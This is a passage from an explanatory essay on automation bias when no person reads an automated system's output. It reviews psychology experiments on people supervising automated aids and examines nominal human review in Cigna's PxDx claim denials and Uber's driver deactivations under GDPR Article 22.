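# Automation bias when no person reads the AI's output

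## What automation bias is and what an unread pipeline is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking or weighing other information. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s from experiments on people who were given a machine's advice, often in simulated cockpits, and researchers have since applied it to medicine, the military and public administration. In nearly all of that work, somebody sees the advice. But a lot of automated output now comes from unread pipelines, which are processes where the output takes effect before any person has read it. For example, a computer compares two databases overnight and a benefit payment stops in the morning, or a program screens a job application and a rejection goes out.

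This makes for a puzzle, because a bias has to belong to somebody. If nobody saw the output, who was biased?

### The vocabulary and its origins

A traveller who walks to the platform an app gives, without checking the departure board, shows a harmless form of automation bias. *Automation*, the psychologist Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of experiments, distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a writer leaves "form" where "from" should be because the spell-checker underlined nothing. A commission error means following a wrong automated instruction even though other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

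Automation complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system less often than its failures warrant, so that the person misses failures or catches them late. A driver who switches on lane-keeping assistance and then answers messages, looking up every ten seconds, is complacent in this sense, even if nothing goes wrong for months. Automation bias instead concerns what someone does with the machine's answer. The two overlap a good deal. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), observed that researchers had mostly studied them separately, and proposed a single model to explain both.

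Both terms come from aviation. In 1976 NASA began collecting incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. In that setting, "complacency" meant a self-satisfaction that made someone less vigilant because they assumed, without justification, that the system was working properly. An early NASA report on the scheme also describes a failure in which vigilance would have been little help. One afternoon in May, radar data processing at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes. The warning that should have alerted controllers that their displays had frozen also failed, so the screens kept showing an apparently normal picture. This was a silent failure, a wrong output that looks normal and raises no alarm. The aviation authorities responded by changing the program to add clearer fault messages.

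The term "automation bias" came later, in the 1990s, when Skitka's group in Illinois and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre, used it to describe a concern about new cockpit aids. The industry had introduced them to reduce human error, but Skitka argued that they might instead create new kinds of error and new opportunities for it.

### Why the concept seems to need a reader

The experiments defined automation bias in terms of a person who could check an automated aid against other evidence. In one, students flew a simulated aircraft while an aid prompted them about events on the screen. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. A student made a commission error by following the aid when the nearby gauges or map contradicted it. Skitka noted that commission errors are logically possible only where there is an aid to follow. By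 the same logic, they also require a person to follow it.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make this feature of the experiments part of the definition, so that automation bias requires the presence of contradicting evidence. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be biased if the flight instruments visibly contradict it, but not if no contrary evidence is available. They then divide the bias into a weak form, in which the person never consults the evidence, and a strong form, in which the person knows of it and follows the machine anyway. The weak form looks to them like negligence. They regard the strong form as a kind of deference, in which the operator hands over judgment that the job required them to exercise.

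Jovchevski and colleagues also don't count it as automation bias when people had no real chance to check the output. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to list possible targets. Analysts sometimes approved a target after a few seconds. Other writers call this automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, to the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify a target or act on what they found, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system and not from a bias in the analysts.

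This definition is sensible if the aim is to judge the operator, but it has an odd consequence for unread pipelines. An agency whose clerks approve a computer's bad decisions without questioning them has a problem with automation bias. Under this definition, the agency could eliminate the problem by removing the clerks, even though every bad decision would still go out.

The solution is probably to look for the reliance somewhere other than in a person reading the output. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They used "abuse" for designers automating functions, and managers installing the result, without due regard for the consequences for human performance, and added that abuse can promote misuse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces the bias to the user,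 the technical design, and the organisation, with its training, policies and procedures. A manager who decides that a system needs no checking can trust it far more than its record warrants without ever seeing one of its outputs.

Some of the older terms can also apply to a pipeline whose output no one reads. A commission error requires someone to receive an instruction, but an omission error requires only someone who takes the absence of an alarm as good news, such as a head of department whose dashboard shows no alerts. Complacency requires only that someone has a duty to monitor the system.

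### Levels of automation and three arrangements

A person can be more or less removed from a system's output, and engineers have a standard way to describe the degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a framework for deciding how far to automate each of a system's functions. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. For choosing an action, the paper uses a ten-level scale, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts entirely by itself. The table below follows a plain-language version of the scale from *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard. The right-hand column sorts the levels into three arrangements that matter for unread pipelines.

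| Level | What the system does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | (No automation of the choice) |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A person decides with advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A person decides with advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A person decides with advice |
| 5 | Acts once the person approves | A person decides with advice |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A person monitors and can intervene |
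| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | No person reads the output before it takes effect |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | No person reads the output before it takes effect |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it | No person reads the output before it takes effect |
| 10 | Acts without human involvement | No person reads the output before it takes effect |

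The scale fits unread pipelines only loosely because it measures who has the authority to act, not whether anyone reads the output. An autopilot ranks high on the scale because it makes thousands of small corrections without asking, but most people would say that the pilot is monitoring it, since he or she sits in front of the instruments and can take over in seconds. Conversely, a process at level 6 is an unread pipeline in practice if the time for a veto runs out over a weekend when the office is empty. Level 5 can become nominal review, in which a person formally approves each output but lacks the time, information or authority to change it. An organisation chart that includes a human approver does not show which arrangement is in place.

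In its standard, the FAA recommends that automation for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk go no higher than level 4, where it suggests a preferred option. The FAA also requires that a failure be unambiguously obvious to the user. These rules apply to aviation systems and do not bind a welfare office or a bank, but any unread pipeline would have trouble meeting the second one because no user is at the screen to notice a failure.

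### One benefit claim, step by step

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman with a part-time job earns 900 a month and receives a housing benefit that depends on her earnings. She declares the 900 correctly. In May her employer's payroll software files the same wage twice, so the tax authority's record for that month shows 1,800.

1. **Data match.** Overnight, the benefit agency's computer compares the earnings she declared with the tax record and finds a gap of 900. A clerk who opened the two records side by side would probably have noticed two identical payments with the same date. No clerk opens them.

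2. **Score or model output.** A program converts the gap, along with other details of the claim, into an estimate of how likely an overpayment is. It comes out at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a newer system a language model, which is a program that generates text after training on a great deal of it, might process the case notes as well and produce the label "undeclared earnings" with a paragraph of reasons. A caseworker could have read the score or the reasons against the file.

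3. **Rule.** Any claim that scores above 0.8 goes to suspension. Somebody chose that threshold, perhaps two years earlier, and has not thought about it much since. If claims above the threshold went into a queue for a caseworker, the score would be advice, and this would be an ordinary case of a person deciding with a machine's help. Here there is no queue.

4. **Letter.** The system fills in a template with her name and the amount, and the letter goes to the printer the same night. An official could have read it before it went out. In the event the first human being to read anything is the woman herself, three days later, and what she reads is the conclusion. The letter mentions undeclared earnings of 900 and leaves out the duplicate entry that produced the figure.

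5. **Payment stopped.** The morning after the match, her payment drops out of the batch that the agency sends to the bank. Finance staff could have read the list of stopped payments. They check the total for some 40,000 claims, and one missing payment does not show in it.

6. **Record updated.** Her file now carries the entry "overpayment, earnings not declared". Next month's scoring run takes that entry as an input, which pushes her score up. A caseworker who opens the file in the autumn can read it too, but by then it looks like an established fact about her.

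So there were at least five places where somebody on the agency's side could have read something before the money stopped or soon after, and a sixth where a later reader would most likely be misled. If the agency had posted the letter two weeks before stopping the payment, the woman would have been a reader of sorts before the decision took effect. That would be better than nothing, but it would leave the checking to the one person in the story who cannot see the agency's data and may not understand the letter.

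The duplicate entry was in the tax record from the first night, and her payslip would have cleared up the matter in a minute. In the experiments with gauges and prompts, a person had both the advice and the contrary evidence but failed to compare them, whereas in this pipeline nobody had the job of comparing them. Each step ran as its designers intended, and everything looked normal, as the Miami radar screens had.

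### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

The story doesn't depend on artificial intelligence. The woman would lose her money in the same way if the score were replaced with a rule that suspends any claim with a gap above 500. Unread pipelines include fixed rules like this one, statistical models that estimate a probability from past cases, and language models that sort documents or write text. Real systems often chain several of these together.

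Many of the best documented cases of misplaced trust in automation involve simple software. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients largely by dividing a year's income evenly across fortnights. In Britain, Kahn and colleagues count 736 wrongful prosecutions of sub-postmasters, the people who run local post offices, based on a faulty accounting system that involved no AI. The British case was not strictly an unread pipeline, because people looked at the false shortfalls and believed them despite substantial evidence to the contrary. Simple rules may dominate this record because courts and inquiries can easily reconstruct arithmetic and because there has been more time to investigate older systems, rather than because simple rules go wrong more often than models do.

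The arrangements around the software carry over from these cases to AI: who decided that no one needed to look, where the contrary evidence was kept, and how a wrong output became a record. The errors themselves carry over less well. A fixed rule fails in the same way every time. If double filing causes an error for one claimant, it does so for everyone whose employer filed twice and whose gap crosses the threshold, and once somebody finds the fault, a programmer can list the affected claims. Anyone with access can also read the rule, which provides some check even when nobody reads the outputs. With a statistical model, staff can measure how often the scores are wrong for a group of people, but often cannot say why one woman scored 0.91. A language model may produce different answers from the same file on different days, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

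Good performance on hard tasks also doesn't reliably predict where a language model will make mistakes. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they were strong on expert-level questions in science and mathematics but weaker on some apparently simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long workflow. Models have improved since, and the weak spots change from one release to the next. The weakness in long workflows is the relevant one for a six-step pipeline, because an early mistake that the system doesn't recover from affects the input to every later step.

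A language model also has an advantage over a rule that only compares two numbers, because it can read the letter of explanation together with the payslip and the two payroll entries. A good model might well flag the duplicate that the rule would have missed, but only if the people who built the pipeline connected it to those documents.

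## What experiments show about people who supervise automation

Nobody compared the two payroll entries in the benefit case, so one remedy is to give somebody that job. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people do this kind of work, mostly with students at simulated control panels. People catch some of a machine's errors, but far fewer than they would have noticed without the machine.

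### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the clearest demonstration, a flight simulation. Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to stay lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone, which happened 100 times. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

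The aid was right 88 times out of 100. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or the gauges, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted them. Only one student followed none of these instructions, and almost a quarter of the group followed all six.

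Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The table breaks down the scores by what the aid did. The last column gives the score the aid would have had if it had been connected directly to the buttons, which the experiment did not test.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct, students without the aid | Correct, students with the aid | Correct, aid alone |
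|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 | 88 |
| Announced nothing | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 | 0 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 | 0 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 | 88 |

The bottom row shows five more correct responses in every hundred with the aid, and anyone deciding on that basis to install it would probably be right. But of the twelve events in the two middle rows, the students handled nearly all without the aid and fewer than half with it. An organisation that tracks only the total won't notice this drop, because the improvement on the 88 ordinary events is larger. The total also counts every event equally. If the twelve had been engine fires and the 88 had been routine position reports, the aid would have done more harm than good.

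The students relied too heavily on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average they guessed that it caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the map and the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid steered no more accurately than the other group, and they found the job just as hard.

### Steady automation and competing work

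How closely people watch a machine depends on how it behaves and on what else they have to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation with three tasks. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout four half-hour sessions. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

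Participants caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Some of the constant automation was consistently mediocre, so missed failures seem to depend as much on how steady the reliability is as on how high it is. When participants had no other task, however, they detected nearly every failure, whether the reliability was constant or varied.

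The automation in this experiment failed fairly often, but real systems may go for months between failures, so that last, reassuring result may not apply to them. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) reduced the failures to one per session. People doing several tasks at once often missed it, and were more likely to do so late in the session than early.

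These conditions are common in offices. A manager with a full inbox who oversees a benefit system that runs the same way every night is much closer to the 33% condition than to the 82% one. The manager also oversees the system for far longer than half an hour, which leaves more time to lose interest.

### Looking without seeing

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one and people move their attention to the work that seems to need it. On this account, automation bias comes largely from the same process. Someone who follows a wrong instruction from the machine has often done so because they never attended to the gauges, not because they compared the two and trusted the machine more.

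One of Skitka's later studies supports this. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in the first engine, but the gauges indicate that the second is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Some students favored one source, but as a group they followed whichever was more reliable. The bias almost disappeared when students were shown both pieces of evidence. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting the result.

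*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that checking an aid's output is less of a safeguard than it sounds, so an organisation that simply requires people to check may not be doing enough. The experimenters trained engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid offered a diagnosis. To verify it, students had to click on the relevant readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The clicks gave the experimenters a record of every reading each student opened.

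The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had its help, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In a comparison group of 14 who worked without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Surprisingly, click records showed that 11 of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

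A second experiment, with 88 students, tried to explain those cases. The experimenters stopped the simulation right after the students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six hadn't checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report the readings. Three remembered the normal nitrogen flow that the diagnosis implied, although the screen had shown a much lower one. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing".

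Only one of the eleven knew about the contradiction and followed the machine anyway, which is the strong form of automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' scheme. The numbers are small, so the exact proportions don't mean much. But the finding is a problem for anyone who relies on an audit trail, because an official who is logged as having opened a file may not have taken in anything in it that contradicted the computer.

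### What training and a second crew member changed

In an experiment by Skitka, students who flew in pairs made as many omission and commission errors as students who flew alone. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring and were also given multiplication problems to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which automation bias also persisted among professional pilots in two-person crews.

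The same experiment compared several warnings. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. Half of them also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither the requirement to verify nor the prompt made a measurable difference. A third group heard an explanation of automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, which the gauges contradicted, compared with 3.84 among students with the ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce omission errors. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction can remind students of the training, but nothing reminds them when the aid fails to announce an event.

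Seeing an aid fail seems to reduce automation bias more than a warning does. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had only seen it succeed. Students who had seen the early failure also went on checking about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group. Their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their habit of checking lasted.

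### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had anticipated much of this a decade before the experiments. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses chemical plants and similar industrial processes, where engineers were replacing manual control with computers. She observed that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. One of those tasks is noticing when the automation has gone wrong.

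She gave several reasons why this is a bad job for a person. Vigilance research had found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, which is what went wrong on the radar screens in Miami. Managers can make the operator write down the readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

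An operator who no longer runs the process by hand also gradually forgets how, yet he is most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened and he needs to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them manually, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills. Similarly, people in a benefits office who have only ever managed the software might miss a duplicate payroll entry that caseworkers who spent years assessing claims by hand would recognise at once.

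Bainbridge's most serious objection was that if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A person monitoring it can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", because if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the person has no clear standard to judge by.

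Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, not that engineers stop automating. She warned that control systems can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. She also thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

### Is complacency a real phenomenon?

Safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency explains little. They treat it as an example of a "folk model", a familiar label used in place of an account of what happened. They object that such a model replaces one large term with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no observation can refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They would rather study what people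 do than infer uncertain states of mind.

This criticism is fair to make of many accident investigations. If a pilot misses a warning and an investigator writes that the pilot was complacent, the investigator has mostly repeated that the pilot missed the warning. The criticism applies less to the better experiments. Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings a student needed for each diagnosis, then counted how many the student opened. This measures performance rather than a mental state, much as Dekker and Hollnagel wanted. Their predictions could also fail, and some did. Manzey and colleagues expected students with more highly automated aids to follow the wrong diagnosis more often, but found no significant difference. They also expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make students more likely to accept a wrong one, but it didn't.

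A different criticism is that not looking can be sensible. Someone who constantly checks a reliable machine is wasting time they need for other work. Missing a failure doesn't prove that a person monitored too little, since even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that an output is wrong, *L* is the loss, measured in time, if nobody catches the error, and *c* is the time needed for a check that would always catch it. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong and an agency needs ten hours of staff time to correct an error, a check saves 0.6 minutes on average, so a three-minute check isn't worthwhile. If the claimant also loses the equivalent of 90 hours through missed rent and phone calls, the check saves six minutes on average and is worthwhile.

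So whether a person is complacent depends partly on whose losses count. It also depends on *p*, and somebody who never checks has no good way of knowing *p*. The experiments partly support this objection. The students in the first capsule experiment gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening about 93% of the essential ones, which looks like a sensible way to save effort. The objection is a weaker excuse for the 11 students who did all the work of checking and gained nothing from it. It is also weaker in the flight simulation, where a check took only a glance at another part of the screen.

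In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since extended this criticism to the whole field. They argue that it inherited a picture of the human being as a faulty machine part, and so treats variation in human performance as a defect to train or design away. They say this variation keeps systems running, because work never goes quite as its designers imagined. They cite a study of anaesthetists who got new patient monitors. Before each heart operation, the team had to go through an elaborate set-up routine it had devised to make the displays usable, and the staff came to call the result the "normal" screen.

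This is a useful corrective to research that mostly counts people's errors. Even the aided students in the flight simulation correctly handled between five and six of the twelve events that the aid mishandled, without being told which ones those were. If Hollnagel and Dekker are right, an organisation that takes people out of a process also loses the corrections they make, and it may not have known they were making them.

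The most practical doubt is whether experts would do better on their own tasks than these students did. The students in the flight simulation had practised for ten minutes at most and those in the capsule study for a few hours, and none had a real aircraft or crew at risk. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with icing on a simulated aircraft. An aid that identified where the ice was improved their decisions when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's handling that something didn't fit. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response. Expertise therefore doesn't remove the effect, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, reached the same conclusion. Expertise may well reduce the effect, however.

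### Reliance on AI advice in 2025 and 2026

In *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall. The researchers also measured a 7% rate of automation bias, which they counted when an expert gave up a correct first estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the consequences worse.

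As in Skitka's simulation, automation improved overall performance but introduced some new errors, though these were much less common among the pathologists. Their expertise may partly explain the difference. The study's design may also have helped, because the pathologists committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas in most workplaces people see the machine's answer first.

A trial with doctors found a larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who got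 the unaltered recommendations. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, which evidently did not protect them fully. The trial measures the harm from bad advice, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because nobody in it worked without AI.

Outside medicine, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot. The researchers set the chatbot to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Participants' accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. The participants were members of the public, not experts. The fall was about twice the pathologists' 7%, although the two studies measured different things.

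GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on cases like these. A planted error rate of one in two is also much higher than a hospital would tolerate. But the experiments from the 1990s give some reason to expect that as models improve, people will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because they will be used to a system that is nearly always right.

### From little monitoring to none

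All of these studies had a person supervising the automation, so they cannot provide a rate of automation bias for a process that nobody watches. They can provide an estimate of the supervisor's contribution, which an organisation loses when it removes the supervisor.

In the flight simulation, the aid alone would have scored 88 out of 100, and the students using it scored 88.67. Skitka noted how closely their performance matched the aid's reliability. The students responded correctly to 5.64 of the events that the aid got wrong, but erred on 4.97 of those it got right. If all errors were equally serious, removing the students would have made almost no difference, and an agency could reasonably use a result like this to argue that its clerks add little.

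Removing the students would still change which errors occurred. The errors made with them in place were a mixture of the aid's failures and human slips, but the students kept about half of the aid's twelve failures from taking effect. All twelve would have gone through with the aid alone. That hardly matters in a simulator, where a neglected gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, but a wrongly stopped benefit payment doesn't correct itself. The ratio of failures caught to slips made would also differ in another job, so the near-tie in this experiment can't settle whether a real office should keep its reviewers.

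The experiments are least informative about how trust develops when no one is checking. In the capsule study, the students' trust rose while the aid kept getting things right and dropped sharply after one failure, which made them careful. They knew about the failure because they were there when it happened. A head of department whose system's output goes unread gets a long run of apparent successes without seeing the failures that would interrupt it. None of these experiments tested anyone in that position.

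## When an output counts as unread

Organisations rarely say that nobody reads their system's output. When somebody challenges a decision, the organisation often points to an employee who approved it, as Cigna and Uber both did in court. The dispute is then about what that employee actually did.

### Four questions

Four questions settle most of these arguments:

1. Did a person see the output before it took effect?
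2. Did that person have the information behind it?
3. Did they have time to compare the two?
4. Could they change the result, and did they ever do so?

If the answer to the first question is no, the process is an unread pipeline. If it is yes but the answer to any of the others is no, the process is nominal review. The two are much the same to the person who receives the letter, but the organisation is probably worse informed under nominal review because it believes it has a check.

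The first question is about the output, so a person elsewhere in the process doesn't count. In Australia's automatic payment cancellations, for example, an officer recorded a fact and the system imposed the penalty. The finance staff in the invented benefit case also didn't see the decision about the woman's claim in any useful sense.

The second question matters because a reviewer who sees only a score of 0.91 can do little more than agree with it or have a bad feeling about it. To answer the third, an organisation can time an experienced employee working through twenty cases properly and compare the result with the time reviewers actually spend.

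An organisation can't interpret its reviewers' approvals without a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. Suppose one output in 100 is wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors. She should change about five outputs in every 1,000, and the chance that she changes none is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%. So if she has approved 1,000 in a row, either the system is wrong much less often than that or she isn't really reviewing it. But if only one output in 10,000 is wrong, she has a 95% chance of changing none of the 1,000 even when she is reviewing them, so her approvals are almost no evidence either way.

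The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful when it actively improves decisions rather than being a formality. It also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This presumption sensibly puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which has records that the person affected lacks.

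### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a process that the American health insurer Cigna has used to review claims for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure acceptable. If it is, Cigna can pay automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs, to sign the denial.

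In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees described doctors signing denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, but it did not offer another figure. Even if doctors spent less time on the obvious claims and more on the hard ones, an average of 1.2 seconds leaves time for few careful reviews. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, which is enough for three-minute reviews of only 2,000 claims, or fewer than 1% of the total. If the true average were ten times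 higher, more than nine claims in ten would still go without a three-minute review.

Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors saw no patient records. Cigna's lawyers wrote that the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even by Cigna's account, the doctors had roughly the same information as the software. That information is enough to confirm that two codes don't match, but often not enough to tell whether a patient needed the test.

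Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who looked at his medical record found that the test had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. One case can't provide an error rate, but this one shows that the codes left out information in the medical record that justified the test.

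The doctors could formally have refused to sign. Cigna's lawyers say that a medical director approved a denial only if he or she agreed with it, and that directors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the test was necessary. But neither the lawyers nor ProPublica gave a figure for how often a director declined to sign. An appeal also comes after the denial has taken effect, and Cigna estimated internally that only 5% of people would appeal.

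A doctor who is free to disagree may also be penalized for doing so. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a former medical director who reviewed files that nurses had prepared. She found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases. In one file, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. By her account, her bosses didn't want to hear about the mistakes and told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. This was a different process from PxDx, but it suggests that a reviewer with enough time can find such mistakes, and that pressure from her bosses might lead her to stop looking for them.

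The arguments for PxDx would be decent ones for an openly automated process, but the plans in the lawsuit included a promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The best argument is that the work didn't need a doctor. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing the codes is clerical work, and a doctor who repeats it adds little except cost. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient. Cigna also stresses that PxDx is not AI and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

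That promise is central to the case. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the judge also reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he did not find that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds.

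The judge also sided with Cigna in part, dismissing the plaintiffs' direct claim for unpaid benefits. He found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had their claims go through PxDx, since Cigna sends a distinctive letter after a PxDx denial and had sent none to them. They had blamed a process whose output no person read for denials made another way, which is an easy mistake for someone outside the company.

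According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that the parties filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had scheduled the trial for the end of November 2027. Those documents may eventually show how long the doctors took. The 1.2-second figure comes from leaked company records. Cigna denies it, and no court has tested it yet.

### Uber and the word "solely"

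European law has addressed a version of the first question since a 1995 directive on data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, kept the rule in Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

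Taken literally, "solely" would make the right easy to avoid, because an employer could have someone approve each decision without reviewing it. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in their 2018 guidance, which requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. That covers the second question and half of the fourth. The guidance doesn't set a minimum review time, but one second is too short to consider all the relevant data.

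In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the rule to Uber, which had deactivated four drivers' accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber sent each driver a message accusing them of fraud, and three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. Uber told all four that its decision was final. It argued that people had been involved because staff on a risk team had reviewed the cases.

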